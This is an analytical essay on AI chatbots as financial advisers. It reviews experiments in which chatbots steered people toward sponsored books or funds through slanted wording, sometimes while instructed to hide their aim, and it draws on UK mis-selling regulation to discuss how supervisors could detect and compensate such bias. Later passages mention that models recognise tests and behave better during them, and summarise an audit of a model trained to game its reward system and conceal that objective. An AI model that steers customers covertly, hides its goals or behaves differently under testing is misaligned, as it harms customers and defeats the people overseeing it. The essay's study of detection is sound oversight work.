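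Moving sponsored books to the top of a chatbot's list had little effect, which is mildly reassuring about firms that control only the order of products. The influence came from the chatbot's wording. It added caveats to its descriptions of other books or made them sound unappealing, and both were more closely associated with successful steering than praising the sponsored book was. It rarely made things up. A pension chatbot could similarly describe a personal pension in three enthusiastic paragraphs and the employer's scheme in one dull sentence, and to spot the bias the customer would have to notice what that sentence left out.

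The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different volunteers. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. But more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book, compared with about one in five if they had chosen at random.

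Sponsorship was random, so none of this shows that participants ended up with a worse book. When offered $1 instead of their book, participants persuaded by the chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Satisfaction is less reassuring when the product is worse, as it was for some investors in the fund experiment. They rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

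### Noticing without resisting

Customers who notice biased advice may still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products. This time 61% noticed the steering, probably because a preference between two products is easier to spot than one spread across thousands of books. About 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one. The steering worked better on people who had not noticed it, but it still had a clear effect on those who had. The purchases were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following the advice.

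General warnings can have the same weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less and found it less objective, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The effect on trust was small, so the study could have missed a similarly small effect on their judgement.

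This matters for financial advice because agreeing with customers helps sell to them. The Indian insurance agents went along with shoppers' mistaken preferences. A customer who already wants the wrong policy has little reason to suspect a chatbot that recommends it.

### A warning that worked

Fabian Herweg, who led the fund experiment, said in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) that transparency about the use of AI was "not enough". His experiment did not compare labelled with unlabelled AI, but a later one did and supported the same conclusion. The later experiment also found that one kind of transparency helped.

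Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, support rose by 13.1 points. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the instruction to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

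This warning halved the effect when the others did so little, perhaps because the third group knew exactly which view the chatbot was promoting and that it had been instructed to do so. The bank's investors did not know which fund the chatbot favoured. The "Sponsored" labels identified the promoted books but did not disclose that the chatbot had been instructed to promote them. People also tend to have opinions about government policy to fall back on, whereas the book buyers had no particular reason to think a sponsored title was worse.

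None of these studies showed investors the bank's instruction to promote fund A, which would be an obvious next experiment. Even if showing it worked, the method could only be used when the bias comes from a written instruction. A chatbot trained on years of successful sales could learn to omit exit charges without any such instruction in its system prompt.

### When human advisers come clean

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make human advisers give worse advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Their advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned money when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more the higher the estimator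 guessed, and in half of those cases a note below the advice said so.

The jars of coins held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict of interest $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16, according to Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Even the advisers paid for accuracy tended to undervalue the coins, so advisers' private estimates are a fairer standard than the true value. Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by $3.32 over those estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict by more than $7. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, and they earned less when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden.

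The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimator to mark their figure down, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on clients to follow the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the client chose the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52% of clients agreed, compared with 81% when they disclosed it. Clients trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt.

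Much of this probably applies less to chatbots. A customer alone with a phone has no adviser to offend, and clients in the prize-draw experiments resisted bad advice more often when they chose in private. A chatbot also doesn't need to feel less guilty before it exaggerates. Salvi and colleagues found that their models used nearly the same persuasive tactics with and without the labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. That tactic could work, since *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers can take a blogger's disclosure as evidence of expertise, though less so when they stop to think about it.

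### Replies in defence of disclosure

Disclosure by human advisers has worked better in other studies. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews two experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. In one, clients learned the true values after each round and advisers could build a reputation. In the other, clients could punish bad advice. Professional standards may help too. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among working financial and medical advisers, whose professions often expect them to put clients first, but tended to increase it among research participants who were only playing the role of financial advisers.

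Cain and Banker object that the two favourable experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. In the punishment experiment, the system automatically penalised such advice whenever a client asked for sanctions. Real advisers can plausibly believe what they recommend, as the Canadian fund sellers did, and a client whose fund does badly can't easily tell whether bias or bad luck was to blame.

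For a chatbot, the objection is strongest with products such as pensions, where feedback comes too late to expose the adviser. A professional code could in principle influence a model through its training, but Sah studied people who already belonged to a profession, so the results don't show whether a model would respond to disclosure in the same way.

### A second opinion and time to think

Most of the AI experiments gave people one short conversation and nobody else to ask. Real customers can compare the chatbot's answer with other sources, as most of the AI users in Yonder's survey did. Customers who suspect bias can also ask the chatbot for a neutral table, but most of the book buyers did not suspect any.

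In one of the experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, a second adviser helped people discount biased advice, but only when the conflicted advice was clearly biased and clients received both opinions at the same time, knowing which adviser had a conflict of interest and which did not. Someone who consults a bank's chatbot and then a price-comparison site a few days later meets few of these conditions.

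A persuasive chatbot also doesn't change every decision. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human, yet donations did not differ between the groups. This may be because people already know how they feel about giving to charity. Advice could have more effect on whether they accept a 9% management fee, since few people have a settled view on that.

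The chatbots in the fund and book experiments were also explicitly told to promote something. A bias that arises by accident in training could be weaker and harder for customers to spot. The book experiment gives some idea of how such a bias might affect customers. When told to hide its aim, the chatbot was less persuasive, but it still led 40.7% of participants to a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

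In the prize-draw experiments, clients followed bad advice less often after a cooling-off period. Disclosure from an outside source also helped. A customer who reads about the bank's bonus in an independent guide and decides the next day is probably better protected than one who sees the same disclosure above the chat. An assistant that offers to complete the purchase in the same conversation makes it easy to skip the wait.

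## Would limits on commission and sales targets work for AI advisers?

Customers often follow biased advice even when they know about the conflict of interest, so regulators have also tried to remove the conflict. Britain banned commission on investment advice, then banned most fees for pension-transfer advice that were due only if the transfer went ahead. It also issued guidance on how firms should reward sales staff. All three measures work by changing how people are paid, and an AI adviser isn't paid.

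### The 2013 ban on commission

At the end of 2012 the FSA stopped investment advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommended. Advisers had to charge their clients instead. The same package of rules, the Retail Distribution Review, required better qualifications and clearer information about charges.

The *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), conducted by Europe Economics for the FCA, found early on that sales of products that had paid high commission fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. The growth of online investment platforms did not fully explain such an abrupt change just as the rules took effect. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commission, but advice became more expensive for some clients, and Europe Economics could not tell whether the total cost of investing had gone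 up or down.

Most firms adopted contingent charges, which clients pay only if they buy. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser's bias depends on how much more they earn from one option than from another. The commission ban reduced that difference between two funds, but an adviser with contingent charges still earned nothing by telling the client to buy neither.

A firm can also do without commission by selling its own products, since an adviser who recommends only the parent company's funds still brings it revenue. Restricted advice covers a limited range of products or providers. Only 13% of firms gave solely restricted advice in 2019, but they earned almost 40% of the industry's advice charges, according to the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020). Some of these firms recommended several companies' products, so the 40% overstates in-house sales.

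Yearly charges for ongoing advice also grew as a share of advice revenue, from 60% in 2016 to 70% in 2019. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice put more than 90% of new clients on the ongoing service. The FCA worried that some of these clients were paying for a service they did not need.

### The same fee for staying or leaving

The 2013 ban still allowed contingent charges, which clients pay only if they transfer, and most of the steelworkers' advisers used them. At firms with contingent charges, 68% of clients transferred, compared with 28% at firms without them, according to Pensions Age's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers*. Clients who had already decided to leave may have preferred firms that charged this way, so the charges may not explain the whole gap.

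From October 2020, firms had to charge the same amount whether they advised a client to transfer or to stay. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA pushes ahead with plans to improve DB transfer market* (2020), the exceptions were clients in serious financial hardship or with a condition likely to kill them before 75. Firms could also offer "abridged advice", a cheaper first stage that could end only in a recommendation to stay or a statement that the right choice was still unclear.

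In *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, FCA economists Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) compare firms that had used contingent charges with firms that had not. They estimate that the ban led 129 firms to stop giving transfer advice within a year of its announcement, and 195 by September 2022, though one version of their analysis found no significant effect. Insurance for advisers had also become much more expensive, and rising interest rates later made transfers less attractive. The evaluation did not measure whether advice had become more suitable, which is the most important question, because the FCA decided that checking would cost too much.

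The FCA had expected fees for clients who transferred to fall by £2,500 to £3,500. Instead, the average fee for clients advised to transfer rose from about £6,900 just before the ban to about £7,100 two years later, though it fell after adjusting for inflation. Clients advised to stay had often paid nothing before the ban, but by late 2021 their average fee was about £4,000.

Firms could not charge more for recommending a transfer, but they could still decide whom to advise, and they may also have become choosier. Calculated from Bridger and colleagues' yearly totals, the share of advised clients who transferred rose from 55% in the year to March 2020 to 62% in the year to March 2022, although the number of transfers fell by almost a third.

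Advisers also kept a financial interest in what happened after the transfer. The FCA's forecast assumed a transfer worth £350,000 and a contingent fee of 2%, or £7,000. At the average ongoing charge of 0.8% a year, an adviser managing the same money would earn £2,800 a year and match that fee in two and a half years. To limit this conflict, the FCA made advisers consider a workplace pension for the client's money and justify any other choice, because clients in workplace pensions are less likely to need ongoing advice. More clients moved into workplace pensions, but they were still a small minority.

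### Bonuses without a ban

The FSA's January 2013 guidance on incentives let firms keep sales bonuses, but told them to work out how each scheme might encourage mis-selling and to change any whose risks they could not control. The FSA thought firms were very unlikely to be able to control the risks of retrospective accelerators, which backdate bonuses. Senior managers had to approve the schemes, and the people checking sales had to be sufficiently independent of the sales team. The FSA also warned firms against putting the same pressure on staff through sales targets or performance reviews instead.

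*Banks replacing bonus schemes after FCA mis-selling crackdown* (Knapman, 2014) reports that all the major banks had replaced or changed their bonus schemes by March 2014. The FCA still found that one in ten firms with sales teams had higher-risk schemes and did not seem to be managing them properly. The consumer campaigner Martin Lewis told Knapman that staff who missed targets still faced performance management. He also thought many staff and junior managers followed "the old sales rhythms, even without incentive".

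Lewis was giving an opinion, but a chat model could easily have the same problem. Suppose a bank stops rewarding its model for completed sales but continues training the same model, which has already learned from years of successful sales chats. If the new reward signal doesn't penalise leaving out exit charges, the model may keep leaving them out. The bank would have to train it to stop or return to a version from before the sales training.

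### Four rules for an AI adviser

The British measures suggest four rules for AI.

| Rule | British precedent | What a supervisor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue term in the reward signal | The commission ban and the equal fee for transfer advice | The scoring formula, the source of the training chats, and the score for good advice to buy nothing |
| No product margin in the model's data | The commission ban | The system prompt, the product catalogue and the rules for ranking products |
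| No choice of model version by sales alone | The guidance on bonuses and targets | Results for every version the firm tried, including those it rejected, and the reasons for its choice |
| A tuning team separate from the team with revenue targets | The guidance on managers' conflicts of interest | The bonuses and targets of everyone who can change the model or its prompt, and contracts with outside suppliers |

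The equal-fee rule is the better guide for designing the reward signal. If every sale scored 1, whatever the product, the scoring would not directly train the model to recommend one pension over another. But it would still reward the model for persuading Amanda Pollock to buy one, so advice to stay in the health service scheme must be able to score as high as a sale.

Keeping margins out of the model's data is hard because customers need to know a product's charges, which often indicate what the firm earns. Hiding the margin may also achieve little, because naming the sponsors was enough to sway GPT-3.5 Turbo in the flight experiments. A chatbot that doesn't know the firm's margin can't tell a customer who asks, but the firm could state it on a separate, fixed page that has no part in choosing the recommendation.

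The word "alone" in the third rule leaves a large gap. The FSA warned that combining sales with measures of quality would be less effective if sales still dominated. Suppose a firm scores each version of its chatbot by

score = *w* × sales + (1 − *w*) × quality

The version that mentions exit charges scores 100 for both sales and quality. The version that omits them sells 30% more, so it scores 130 for sales but only 80 for quality. It has the higher overall score whenever *w*, the weight given to sales, is above 0.4, so sales can decide the result even when they count for less than half. A stricter rule would reject any version that omits exit charges, however well it sells.

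Small firms may find it impractical to separate teams, and the FSA accepted that small advice firms might not need an independent team to check sales. Such a firm will probably buy its chatbot from a supplier, and if the contract pays the supplier for each completed sale, the supplier is in effect earning commission. The guidance already makes a firm responsible for the sales incentives of representatives who act on its behalf. The same principle could apply to the incentives of the companies that tune its chatbot.

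### Ways for revenue to return

A firm could follow the first rule and still train its chatbot to protect revenue. Suppose a bank scores each answer 1 if the customer is still with the bank a year later and 0 otherwise. A customer has £20,000 in savings, and a competitor pays one percentage point more interest, worth £200 a year. If the chatbot mentions the competitor, 40% of such customers leave. If it praises the bank's app instead, 5% leave. The honest answer therefore scores 0.60 on average and praising the app scores 0.95, although the formula doesn't include sales, margins or revenue.

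Customer ratings have a similar weakness. Training on them led the shopping chatbot to invent product features. The FSA told firms to measure whether they had treated customers fairly, not just whether customers were satisfied.

A ban on particular terms in the formula will therefore miss some of the bias. A better rule would require that when two answers are equally good for the client, the one that earns the firm more does not score higher on average. This would cover ratings and retention as well as sales. The rule is easy to apply to two funds that follow the same index, but much harder to apply to a pension, where experts may disagree about which answer is better.

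None of these rules deals with a chatbot whose product list contains only the bank's own funds. A rule modelled on the workplace-pension one could require the bank to include the customer's existing pension and a cheap outside fund in every comparison, and to explain any recommendation to choose something else. But few clients moved into workplace pensions after 2020, which suggests that advisers who have to consider an alternative often don't choose it.

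### Who went without advice?

Critics of the commission ban say it left ordinary savers without help. O'Brien (2016), in *The Commission Conundrum*, reports that 67% of sales were made without advice in 2013–14, up from 40% before the ban, and that the number of advisers had fallen by almost 13% since 2009. O'Brien ran an American group that lobbied for annuity sellers. Her adviser figures start three years before the ban, and the growth of online platforms would have increased sales without advice anyway. The FCA counted about 35,000 advisers in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019.

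Europe Economics found little evidence that advice had become much less available, since most advisers were willing to take on more clients. But some people who saw the true price for the first time decided advice was not worth paying for. Banks had also withdrawn many of their advisers, partly for other reasons, and those advisers had been good at prompting people to invest who would never have thought of it themselves.

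The ban may not have caused a large fall in the use of advice, but small savers still found it expensive. The share of adults taking regulated advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020, yet the average client had more than £150,000 under advice. Firms told the FCA that taking on a new client cost about £1,000. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, a client would need to invest about £41,700 for the charge to cover that cost. Most people who might need advice and were willing to pay for it would pay no more than £250.

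This leaves a large potential market for cheap AI advice. In 2020 about 8.4 million adults had at least £10,000 they could invest and had received no formal help in the previous 12 months, though many of them thought they did not need any. Price was not the only obstacle. Robo-advice was already available, but only 1.3% of adults had used it. Many people did not recognise the brands, were uneasy about relying on an algorithm or wanted to speak to a person.

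### AI advice with nothing to sell

Cheap advice could fill this gap only if it were good enough. Two studies from 2026 tested general-purpose models without instructing them to promote anything.

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's College London, 2026) summarises a study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy in which 190 professional advisers and nine AI models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals, but this did little to reduce long-term volatility. With the most cautious AI set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation.

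Fees remove most of that difference. A 1% yearly fee would cut the result with a human adviser to about £190,300, and a fee above 1.03% would leave the client with less than free advice from even the most cautious AI. At the average British charges of 2.4% at the start and 0.8% a year, the client would end up with about £193,000, only £4,000 more than with that AI.

Most of the AI set-ups also adjusted their recommendations less to each client's circumstances, and this adjustment matters more for suitability than how cautious the advice is on average. The human advisers, however, tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. Some newer models recommended more risk than the humans, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations.

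The fictional clients were wealthy, unlike most people who can't afford advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary users by asking 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated the lifetime results of following the advice, with changing pay, spells of unemployment and uncertain investment returns.

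The advice would have moved most people closer to what economic theory recommends. With GPT-5.2, almost everyone over 30 would have built up substantial savings, and more than 99% of people would have invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds. The model was worse at adapting its advice to events. It had people cut spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and spend too little in retirement.

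The quality of the advice also depended on the question, and a detailed request written by the researchers produced better advice than ordinary people's requests. People with low financial literacy would have retired with about 5% less wealth than those with high literacy, and women with about 5% less than men. Roughly two-thirds of the gender difference in investment advice came from men and women asking different questions. The rest appeared when Choukhmane and colleagues changed only the stated gender, so removing sales incentives would not remove every bias.

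Neither study followed real customers. Choukhmane and colleagues also sorted the advice into broad types of investment, such as diversified share funds and individual shares, so a model that sent everyone to an expensive share fund would have looked as good as one that chose a cheap fund. Much of the harm from mis-selling could come from that difference in cost.

### Who should pay for free advice?

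The best argument for commission is that biased advice can be better than none. The FCA calculated that £10,000 held in cash from 2008 would have grown to £11,720 by 2018, while the same sum in investments would have grown to £21,905. Suppose a commission-funded chatbot had persuaded a saver to invest, but in a fund that cost an extra 1% a year. The saver would have finished with about £20,000, roughly £1,900 less than in the cheaper fund but over £8,000 more than in cash. Shares did well in this period, though, and in a bad decade the saver could have finished with less than in cash.

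This works only when the customer would otherwise leave money idle. Pollock would have had a good pension, and many PPI customers would have been better off buying nothing.

Customers paid for commission-based advice through product prices, so it wasn't really free. The FCA also argued in *Pension transfer advice* (2020) that "supposedly free advice" makes it harder for good advisers to stay in business, because they need to earn something when they tell people to keep their existing pensions. A company that charges for an impartial chatbot could face the same difficulty if its competitors offer free chatbots that earn money from sales.

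But contingent charges did help some people. Clients who transferred covered the cost of advising those who stayed, and the FCA accepted that its ban would make advice harder to get for some, including a minority who would benefit from a transfer. Oxera (2015), an economics consultancy, argued that blanket controls on commission were unlikely to work because each market had different problems. Better Finance's *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022), from a group that represents investors, answered the industry's case for commission by pointing to the Netherlands, where three in four consumers are clients of independent advice firms. That figure doesn't show how many of these clients have small savings or receive investment advice.

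Commission is harder to justify for AI advisers because much of its purpose was to pay for a human adviser's time. An extra chat takes far less human work than taking on a new client, which costs £1,000. Someone still has to pay for the model, and few users do, but advertising could cover some of the cost. The conflicts of interest would differ greatly between advertisers. A fund manager might gain if a chatbot recommends the wrong pension, but a supermarket would not. A regulator could therefore ban adverts for financial products in conversations about money and still let grocery adverts fund the advice.

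## Could supervisors detect AI mis-selling and compensate its victims?

A regulator that restricts sales rewards still has to find out what advisers tell customers. In 2012 the FSA used mystery shopping to check how high-street banks were advising people with money to invest. It hired a research company to send in volunteers who posed as customers and recorded every meeting.

The volunteers made 231 visits to six firms between March and September. Most asked about investing £30,000 to £40,000 for at least five years, and all truthfully answered the advisers' questions about their own finances. The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reports that the advice was good in about three-quarters of visits. In 11% it was unsuitable, and in another 15% the adviser had not asked enough to know whether it was suitable. One adviser learned that a customer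 owed about £9,000 on credit cards and recommended investing instead of paying off the debt.

The FSA was confident that the results represented each firm's wider sales, but the 231 visits averaged only about 38 per firm. If 10 of 38 shoppers at one bank received poor advice, the bank's true rate could be between about 15% and 42%. A sample that size is enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank the banks reliably. The firms agreed to retrain advisers and review old sales, and the FSA began an enforcement investigation into one of them.

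### The same customer twice

With a chatbot, a supervisor could use thousands of invented customers and send each of them twice.

The supervisor would write a description of a customer, with an income, some savings, an existing pension and a question. The firm would supply two copies of its adviser, identical except that product A would earn the firm money in one and product B would in the other. The supervisor would put the same question to both copies in fresh conversations, repeat this with many customers, and count how often each copy recommended B. The customers' interests are the same in both sets, so a difference too large to be chance means the firm's revenue is affecting the advice. The copies should differ in which product belongs to the firm or its sponsor, and not only in the commission, which had little consistent effect in the flight experiments.

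Suppose the adviser recommends B to 20% of customers when A pays the firm, and to 25% when B does. The number of conversations needed with each copy is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

or about 1,100. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no bias, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size. With only 38 conversations per copy, the supervisor could reliably detect nothing smaller than a rise from 20% to about 49%. A five-point bias is worth finding, because a chatbot that advised a million customers would recommend B to 50,000 more of them.

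Using the same customers in both sets can reduce the number of conversations needed. If the adviser makes the same recommendation to 90% of customers whichever product pays, about 310 pairs of conversations are enough.

Someone also has to classify the replies, and a faulty AI judge could hide the bias, as happened at first in the replication of the flight experiments. And the supervisor needs the firm's cooperation, because an outsider with an ordinary account can change the customer's details but not which product pays the firm.

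### Customers the test misses

An average can hide a bias that affects only a few people. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful encouragement only to the 2% of users who would reward it. Suppose a bank's adviser recommends B at the fair rate, in 20% of chats, to 98% of customers, but in 80% of chats to the other 2%. Its overall rate rises from 20% to 21.2%, and a supervisor would need about 18,000 conversations per copy to detect the difference. A supervisor who knew which customers to imitate would need only a few dozen. The best clues to who those customers are would probably come from the firm's sales data, which show who buys without asking about charges.

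Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on tests of a finished model.

### What belongs in the file

File review is cheaper than mystery shopping because the evidence already exists. In December 2011 the FSA fined HSBC £10.5 million over investment advice given by its subsidiary NHFA. An outside reviewer had examined 22 customer files and found wholly suitable recommendations in only two.

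A customer's file can also make a bad sale look suitable. The 2012 mystery shoppers' recordings let the FSA compare what advisers said with what they wrote down. In 17% of visits, the written report was inaccurate or failed to explain the drawbacks of the advice. One woman wanted to invest for three years and then spend the money on a holiday. Her adviser recommended a longer-term product and wrote that she wanted to invest for "at least five years". Another adviser entered a 20-year term to stop the bank's software from classing the customer as cautious. An inspector with only the paperwork would have had little reason to question either sale.

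A saved chat avoids this problem if the firm keeps the actual words. If the firm keeps only an AI-written summary, the summary could change three years to five, just as the adviser did. A later reviewer would need five kinds of record.

| Record | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which adviser the customer used, and whether it reasoned before answering |
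| System prompt | Whether the firm told it to favour a product |
| Product list, with charges and what each product paid the firm | Whether the adviser could have recommended something better that day |
| Full conversation, with any customer data the model received | What the customer asked, and what the adviser left out |
| Metric history | Which versions the firm tried, how well each one sold, and which it dropped |

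All of these records need dates. A manager short of a quarterly target could add a sentence to the prompt for one week and then delete it. If the firm kept only the current prompt, nobody could later find out why sales had risen.

Keeping every chat creates a privacy risk, because chats about money often mention illness, divorce or debt, and a leak would expose those details. Deleting the chats after a few years would reduce that risk, but pension customers may not discover bad advice for decades.

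### Complaints arrive late

Regulators also look for patterns in complaints. According to the National Audit Office, mis-selling accounted for 0.9 million complaints to British financial firms in 2010, a quarter of the total, and 2.7 million in 2014, or 59%. But about 2.3 million of the 2014 complaints concerned PPI, and lenders had sold most of those policies years earlier. The FCA's figures didn't include the date of each sale, so regulators could not use them to tell whether current sales were getting better or worse.

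A firm with a chatbot could look for signs of mis-selling before anyone complains. Some buyers of the savings plan with the exit charge will soon need their money and ask the chatbot why they can't have all of it. If 2% of buyers advised by one version ask this within three months, compared with 0.5% of those advised by another, the firm should read what the first version told them. This check would not detect mis-selling of a pension that nobody tries to leave until retirement.

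A supervisor could make the same comparison between firms. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to find patterns of harm that no individual firm can see. These tools might show, for example, that customers of several banks renting the same model had begun asking the same question about exit charges.

### Running the old cases again

Once a supervisor finds a fault, firms have to find the customers it harmed. Past business reviews, which do this, are slow and expensive. Banks had sold many small businesses interest rate hedging products, which protect borrowers against rising rates, and the FCA later had the banks re-examine those sales. According to the National Audit Office, nine firms paid the independent reviewers £300 million, an average of £33 million each, excluding compensation. The reviewers checked the banks' decisions, which addresses one objection to the Pensions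 Review, where firms judged their own sales.

With complete records, a firm could correct its AI adviser and rerun every old case through it. The software would flag conversations in which the new recommendation differed from the old one, and people would check those.

Suppose a bank has 200,000 old conversations and gave bad advice in 5% of them, or 10,000. The rerun flags 90% of the bad cases and mistakenly flags 10% of the good ones. Reviewers then have 28,000 cases to read instead of 200,000. About 9,000 of those involve victims, and the rerun has missed another 1,000. To estimate how many it missed, the bank could have people read 1,000 of the unflagged cases, which should contain about six victims. Without that check, some victims could go unpaid, as some did at first at Royal & Sun Alliance.

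The rerun itself might take days, whereas the Pensions Review took years.

Supervisors could rerun a case on the original model, with and without any sales instruction in its prompt, to test whether the instruction changed the advice. They would need the old model, and a bank that rents one may lose access when the developer retires it. Mills counted more than 20 releases of leading models between late 2025 and July 2026, and a case may wait years for review. The Pensions Review still had cases waiting in 2002, up to 14 years after the sales.

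If the original model is no longer available, proving that it steered customers is harder than compensating them, because reviewers can judge a recommendation unsuitable without knowing what caused it. They can compare the saved advice with a new assessment by a person or a newer model. But reviewers are supposed to judge suitability by what the adviser could have known on the day of the sale, and a newer model may have learned from its training data how markets moved afterwards. Hindsight can bias human assessors too, so reviewers would need to check a sample of the new assessments for it.

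### Twelve million car loans

When similar sales practices have spread through an industry, a regulator can make every firm compensate customers under the same rules and formula. The FCA adopted such a scheme for British car loans on 30 March 2026. Lenders had let many dealers earn more commission by charging the customer a higher interest rate, which is known as discretionary commission. The scheme covers loans taken out between April 2007 and November 2024 if nobody properly told the borrower about a discretionary commission arrangement, a high commission, or a contract that tied the dealer to one lender.

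The FCA (2026) estimates that 12.1 million loans qualify, with average compensation of £829. If 75% of eligible borrowers take part, lenders will pay £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs, or £9.1 billion in total. Most borrowers would receive

compensation = (estimated loss + commission) / 2 + interest

For loans from April 2014, the estimated loss assumes that a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower than the one charged, for example 8.3% instead of 10%. A borrower with an estimated loss of £500 and a commission of £800 would receive £650, the average of the two, plus interest. At the minimum rate of 3% a year, eight years' interest would add £156. Caps reduce the payment in about a third of cases.

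Lenders had less data on older loans, so the FCA used 21% for those, halfway between 17% and 26%. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) shows how uncertain that figure is. Before April 2014, loans with discretionary commission had an average rate of 13.6%, while the average for other loans was 8.3%, or 39% lower. In the later period the difference was only 13%. These are simple averages, and borrowers' credit records may explain part of the gap. Because records were incomplete, the FCA had to rely heavily on judgement for 4.2 million eligible loans.

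The main argument for a common scheme is cost. The FCA estimates that without one, handling the cases would cost lenders about £8 billion, more than the compensation.

Nobody knows yet whether the scheme will survive. Three lenders and a claimants' group, Consumer Voice, challenged it, and in July a tribunal suspended the requirement to pay. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category when calculating the 17% (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). The FCA expects the error to change average compensation by less than £10 a loan, but £10 on each of 12.1 million loans would be £121 million. It also asked Barclays to pause the settlements it had been offering customers.

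According to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*, payments should begin in 2027 if the scheme survives without an appeal. A revised scheme could delay them until 2028 or later, and some borrowers will have waited 20 years by the time they are paid.

A compensation formula might suit a chatbot that gave thousands of people biased advice from the same prompt. In the paired test, the firm's interest raised recommendations of B from 20% to 25%. If everyone followed the advice, about five of every 25 buyers of B bought it because of the bias, but the test doesn't show which five. If each of them lost £1,000, paying all 25 buyers £200 would return the right total but leave each victim £800 short and give the other 20 money they hadn't lost. Reviewing individual cases would be fairer if the records showed who had been harmed. If they didn't, a formula would be a fallback.

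### A hidden objective

The paired test can miss a bias trained into the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find something similar.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the system used to rate its answers. The model had learned that this system rewarded odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. It included these features, even when chocolate spoiled the dish, and avoided revealing its aim when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

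One team's failure is weak evidence that the task is impossible from outside, but outsiders who test a bank's chatbot are in the same position as that team. The successful teams also had training data that included documents describing the odd preferences, an advantage bank inspectors might lack. A collection of successful sales chats would contain no document explaining that leaving out exit charges increases sales. But bank inspectors would have a good idea of what to look for, since they know which products earn the bank money.

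### Inspectors on the premises

Some AI companies have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

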